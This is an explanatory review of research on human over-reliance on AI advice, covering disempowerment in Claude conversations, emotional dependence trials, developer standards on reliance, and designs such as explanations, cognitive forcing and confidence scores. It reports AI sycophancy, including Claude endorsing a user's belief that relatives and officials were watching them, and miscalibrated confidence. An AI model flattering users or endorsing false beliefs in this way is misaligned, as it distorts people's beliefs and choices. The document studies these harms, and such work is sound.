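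| Where the chatbot expresses doubt | Accuracy of doubtful answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones** | 90% | 90% |
| **10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones** | 60% | 95% |

In the first row, the chatbot's doubt doesn't help users distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and users who reject the doubtful answers will mostly reject correct ones. In the second row, it does help, which gives users' trust the resolution that Lee and See recommended.

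Like the first row, general warnings apply equally to every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found that warnings about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models but not their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer.

### Judgement handed over in real conversations

Laboratory experiments show how a chatbot's manner can affect people, but not how often it harms them in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

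A conversation rarely shows all this, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each relevant conversation from none to severe. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research, with examples based on patterns the researchers found.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
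| **Beliefs** | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives and officials are watching them | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgements** | A user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | A user has Claude write every message to someone they are dating | 1 in 6,000 |

Sycophantic agreement was the most common way a conversation could distort beliefs. In these cases, Claude endorsed what the user already believed more often than it invented false information, which was rare. The user then built on the endorsement.

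Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and rare in those about software. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues did not count deference alone as disempowerment, noting that patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities, but they did record whether a user treated Claude as an authority or seemed dependent on it. Severe dependence, in which someone appears unable to function without the AI, occurred in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of these users asked Claude about nearly every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Severe cases of treating Claude as an authority occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, and some of these users called it "Master".

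Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where users depended on Claude or treated it as an authority, but neither behavior necessarily caused it. A person in crisis may both depend heavily on Claude and ask it to settle painful personal questions. The same model also rated every measure from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on several at once.

Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect classifier. The rate for beliefs implies about 1,140 severe cases in 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 cases, roughly two-thirds of the total. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level, but on a four-level scale this could still hold if many moderate cases were rated severe. They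 say their method gives a broad picture and not precise rates. The count could also be too low, because they could see only one conversation at a time and would have missed harm that built up over weeks.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an AI.

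User ratings matter for training, and users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or on a judgement that was not their own. Some who had sent messages written by Claude later said "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings. A developer that waited to see how users felt later would therefore learn about the first kind of harm but not about the harm from false beliefs.

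Claude is not trained directly on these ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model also favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies scored highest by a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This did not much change how often the replies were disempowering, so the preference model neither encouraged such replies, as raw user ratings might have, nor discouraged them.

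In ethnographic research with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, people consistently said that sustained use had given them more control over their lives. These gains often mattered more to them than their worries about accuracy. The researchers caution that feeling more capable may not translate into lasting ability or real power. The users' accounts are compatible with evidence of disempowerment, because severe cases are rare and most users may benefit. But feeling in control is weak evidence that a user's beliefs are undistorted, because the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs also approved of their conversations.

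### Emotional dependence

People may depend on a chatbot for company as well as answers. In 2025 Fang and colleagues reported a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice, for personal or other conversations. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers randomised the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

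Taking AI away from some users at random avoids this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and blocked 36 AI services in participants' browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

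Emotional attachment is unlikely to explain most of this effect, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help when they went without AI. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact with other people just by being useful, whatever its manner.

The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, versus $5.71 for the others, and fewer of them dropped out before the final survey (14% versus 26%). Participants may also have overstated how much they changed. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

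The experiment is better evidence about loneliness than about dependence. On average, giving up AI had no significant effect on mood, which is some evidence that these users were not distressed without it. But everyone who took part had said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded people who could not get through a day without ChatGPT.

### What developers say about reliance

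AI companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since revised). OpenAI has also set a standard for what it calls emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, this means signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

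The two standards can lead to different conclusions. A man with close friends and a steady job might have a chatbot write all his messages to his girlfriend. The chatbot has not replaced his friends or disrupted his daily life, so OpenAI's definition might not cover him. By Anthropic's standard, his reliance would still be a problem if, on reflection, he wished he had written to her himself. Anthropic's standard covers more kinds of harm but is harder to apply, because a model cannot predict what a user will think in a year.

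Most of the evidence that models meet these standards comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI said an October 2025 update to ChatGPT cut the number of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, based on internal tests and reviews by clinicians. The share of responses that still fall short depends on the starting rate, which can't be worked out from the reduction alone. If 10% fell short before the update, 2% to 3.5% would after it.

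Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. This decline is compatible with the rise in disempowerment potential, since users could be asking Claude to make more of their decisions even as it flatters them less. The company also says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they could miss a pattern of dependence that develops over months.

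### Varying manner and accuracy separately

A trial could settle much of this by varying a chatbot's manner and accuracy independently. Volunteers would use the chatbot for three months, and researchers would add harmless factual questions with known answers to the ones volunteers asked themselves. The chatbot would answer these added questions correctly 80% of the time for some volunteers and 95% for others. A second program would rewrite the chatbot's answers in a plain, warm or highly confident style without changing their content.

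If trust follows accuracy, people will come to rely more on a chatbot that is right 95% of the time than on one that is right 80% of the time, whatever their styles. If manner matters more, they will trust a warm chatbot with 80% accuracy as much as a plain one with 95%. An experiment to test this would need about 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.19 standard deviations in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

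Personal advice needs a different test because it has no answer key. Other volunteers would get either a sycophantic or a neutral adviser, rate its advice that day, and rate it again after three months. If sycophantic advice scored higher than neutral advice at first but lower later, developers could train on the later ratings. If people still liked the sycophantic advice after three months, the researchers would also have to ask the friends and partners involved, since someone who has come to believe something false may never regret the advice.

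At the end, everyone would go without the chatbot for two weeks. If users of the warm or sycophantic versions found this harder than users of the plain or neutral ones, the chatbot's manner would have made them more dependent on it.

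## Can better design make people rely on AI appropriately?

If a chatbot's agreement can raise trust without improving its answers, other features might bring trust closer to the quality of its answers. Designers have tried to do this with explanations, delays, warnings, confidence scores and help that changes with the user's trust. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is.

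Whatever its aim, a remedy can affect the acceptance rate, which is how often people follow the AI's advice overall, and discrimination, which is their ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

A design that only changes how often people follow an AI can appear to improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) shows that people who follow an AI more often can become more accurate without improving that ability. Two designs can also raise accuracy equally when one makes people follow the AI more and the other less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to distinguish cases where people should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

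The difference matters most when the AI is very good. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 two-option questions, and a user follows its advice on a random 80% of them.

| Effect of the design | Right answers kept | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change:** the user follows 80% of all advice | 760 | 10 | 77.0% |
| **A warning** lowers this to 70% | 665 | 15 | 68.0% |
| **A persuasive display** raises it to 90% | 855 | 5 | 86.0% |
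| **Copying:** the user follows all advice | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| **Better discrimination:** the user follows 98% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 931 | 30 | 96.1% |

For each extra error the user corrects because of the warning, they lose 19 right answers. The persuasive display raises accuracy only by making the user copy the AI more often, and changing how often they accept its answers can't alone take them past 95%, the AI's own accuracy. For users to do better than this AI, a design has to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

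### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are supposed to expose bad reasoning, so that people reject the answers it led to. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier experiments seemed to support this, but used AI systems much better than their users. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have produced this gain just by making people follow the AI more.

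Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission test questions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

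Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better overall, so poor writing by the AI is unlikely to be why explanations didn't help more.

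Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, some saw explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

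| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict only** | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| **With separate verdicts** | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| **With an explanation** | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| **With both** | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People with the fullest display were the most accurate, but they also rejected wrong advice least often. They would have done better by copying every one of the AI's verdicts, which would have scored 75%. To beat that score, they needed to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice, but they rejected it only about 1.6 times as often.

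Showing people the two separate verdicts made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted. For cars on which the verdicts agreed, showing them lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same model, and the AI was no more likely to be right when they agreed.

With a stronger AI, displays like these would probably raise accuracy further, because following the AI would lead to the right answer more often. They would also make people less likely to catch the remaining errors.

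### Explanations that people can check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. People then either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer unchecked. If this is right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

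One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies found it 83.5% of the time on their own. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following it on the maze was tedious. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for each right answer rose from one cent to 50 cents, which is consistent with the effect of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

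These explanations helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones because people could check an answer by looking at the route. A person can see whether a line crosses a wall even if they couldn't have found the exit themselves. This kind of explanation should therefore keep working when the AI is far better than its user, as long as checking an answer stays easier than finding one.

In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect the crossing and colour the route could also reject the wrong answer without asking anyone. The researchers also made every error visible in the explanations. Real systems can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a diagnosis or a forecast may have no sign of error as clear as a route crossing a wall.

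For chatbots, the nearest equivalent may be a source the user can open. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Sources can help only if people read them, because people can also trust fabricated ones.

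### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 42% for people working alone.

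The experiment compared three designs with others that showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. One of the three made people answer before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only to people who clicked a button. Each of the 199 people in the analysis tried two designs. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient, averaged over the designs of each type.

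| | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice followed** | 64% | 48% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 8% | 27% |
| **Accuracy on all questions** | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right. It rose by much more on questions the AI got wrong, but there were only a third as many of those, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

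If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing them to think would lower their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. It seems to make them somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but not enough to make up for the right advice it also leads them to reject. Forcing people to think might still be worthwhile if the AI's rare errors were especially harmful, or if people needed the practice.

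Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the questions where its advice was wrong. A company that chose the design its users preferred might therefore make them more likely to be misled by the AI's errors.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

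### Warnings and contrary arguments

Designers can also tell people to be careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures with help from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but the remedies generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

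An AI that argues against a suggestion can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether it performed well or badly. An AI that offered analysis instead of a recommendation reduced both, but only when it performed badly, so this design is little help to someone whose AI is usually right.

Training had mixed results in Skitka's flight simulator, where students became better at resisting wrong instructions but not at noticing missed events.

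### Confidence scores

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence score can vary from one answer to the next. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of the 900 questions where it reports 99% confidence, and on 59% of the 100 where it reports 59%. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If a user who gets 70% of those 100 harder questions right answers them without the AI, overall accuracy rises to 96.1%. If the AI instead reported 95% confidence every time, that figure would be correct on average but wouldn't help the user identify the harder questions.

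In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that reported its confidence. Accuracy rose by 20% when the confidence scores were well calibrated (matched how often the AI was right), but by only 2% when they were not. People tended to accept wrong answers that came with high confidence, and to reject right answers when badly calibrated scores were low.

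People can learn to correct for bad confidence scores in favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Each person made 50 judgements and learned immediately whether each was correct.

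| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first ten judgements | Accuracy in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 62% | 86% |
| **Too high** | 55% | 87% |
| **Too low** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed:** higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people judged an overconfident AI about as accurately as a standard one. Many in the group shown reversed scores could not get used to them. In the last 20 judgements, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of each other group.

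Li and Steyvers made the scores unusually informative. Someone who understood them perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Chatbots' stated confidence can be much less useful, as it was in the trivia tournament.

A stronger AI would also give people fewer errors to learn from. Participants saw about 25 errors in 50 judgements, but would need about 500 to see as many from an AI that was right 95% of the time. Developers could correct the scores more quickly using thousands of past answers, though they would have to repeat this for new kinds of question.

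### Help that changes with the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after each question and tried to correct it when it was too low or too high. When the rating was below 5 out of 10, the next piece of advice came with an explanation supporting it. When the rating was above 8, the advice came with reasons it might be wrong.

In a test with a real language model, people with low trust who got help rejected 44% of the model's right answers, compared with 65% among those who got no help. People with high trust who got help accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56% among those who got none.

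These changes could in principle mean only that people accepted more advice at some moments and less at others, whether or not it was right. To check, Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected. The total is 100% for anyone who accepts advice at random, since someone who accepts 70% of advice this way accepts 70% of the wrong advice and rejects 30% of the right advice. Across moments of low and high trust, the adaptive help lowered the total from 83.5% to 68.2%, which suggests that people got better at telling good advice from bad, though each group had only 30 people.

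Timing seemed to matter. In experiments with a simulated AI, explanations helped less when they appeared with every answer than when they appeared only when users' trust was low or high. Supporting explanations with every answer lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

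The simulated AIs were right 64% or 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 out of 10 was probably too high. The same rating would be reasonable for an AI that is right 95% of the time. With that AI, the design would raise doubts about nearly every answer, so its help would no longer be selective and it would encourage people to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user. The design could instead compare a user's trust with the AI's record on each kind of question and raise doubts only where the AI is weak.

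A product would also need a way to measure how much its users trust it, and few people would want to rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from how the interaction went, but none reliably identified when trust was low or high.

### Testing designs in everyday work

Many of these experiments lasted 20 minutes or less, and participants had to use whatever design they were given. People who use a product for months can stop reading a warning, switch off a delay or choose a competitor's product. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, often switch off its approval requests. A design that improves discrimination in an experiment may therefore fail in everyday use.

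An accounting firm could test this with an AI that decides whether expenses are tax-deductible and is right 95% of the time. For six months, some staff would see only its answers. Others would also see links to the relevant rule and receipt, see a well-calibrated confidence score, or have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Senior accountants who had not seen the AI's answers would decide a random sample of cases. After three months, staff could switch the extra features off.

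The researchers would need to report separately how often people rejected right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. With this AI, rejecting one percentage point more of its right advice cancels the benefit of rejecting 19 points more of its wrong advice. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that people reject would take about 95 wrong answers per group. But detecting a fall from 4% to 3% in the share of right answers that they reject would take about 5,300 right answers per group, and more in practice because each person would judge many of them.

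If staff using one of the designs were right more than 95% of the time, that design would have helped them improve on the AI. If every group was right less than 95% of the time, the firm would get more accurate results by accepting all the AI's answers. Repeating the trial with an older model that was right 80% of the time would show whether the designs stop helping as the AI improves.

The firm should also test longer pieces of work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most studies of over-reliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. An AI's draft of a client letter might get the law right but recommend a poor course of action, so the senior accountants would have to judge each claim and recommendation separately and record which ones the staff had changed.
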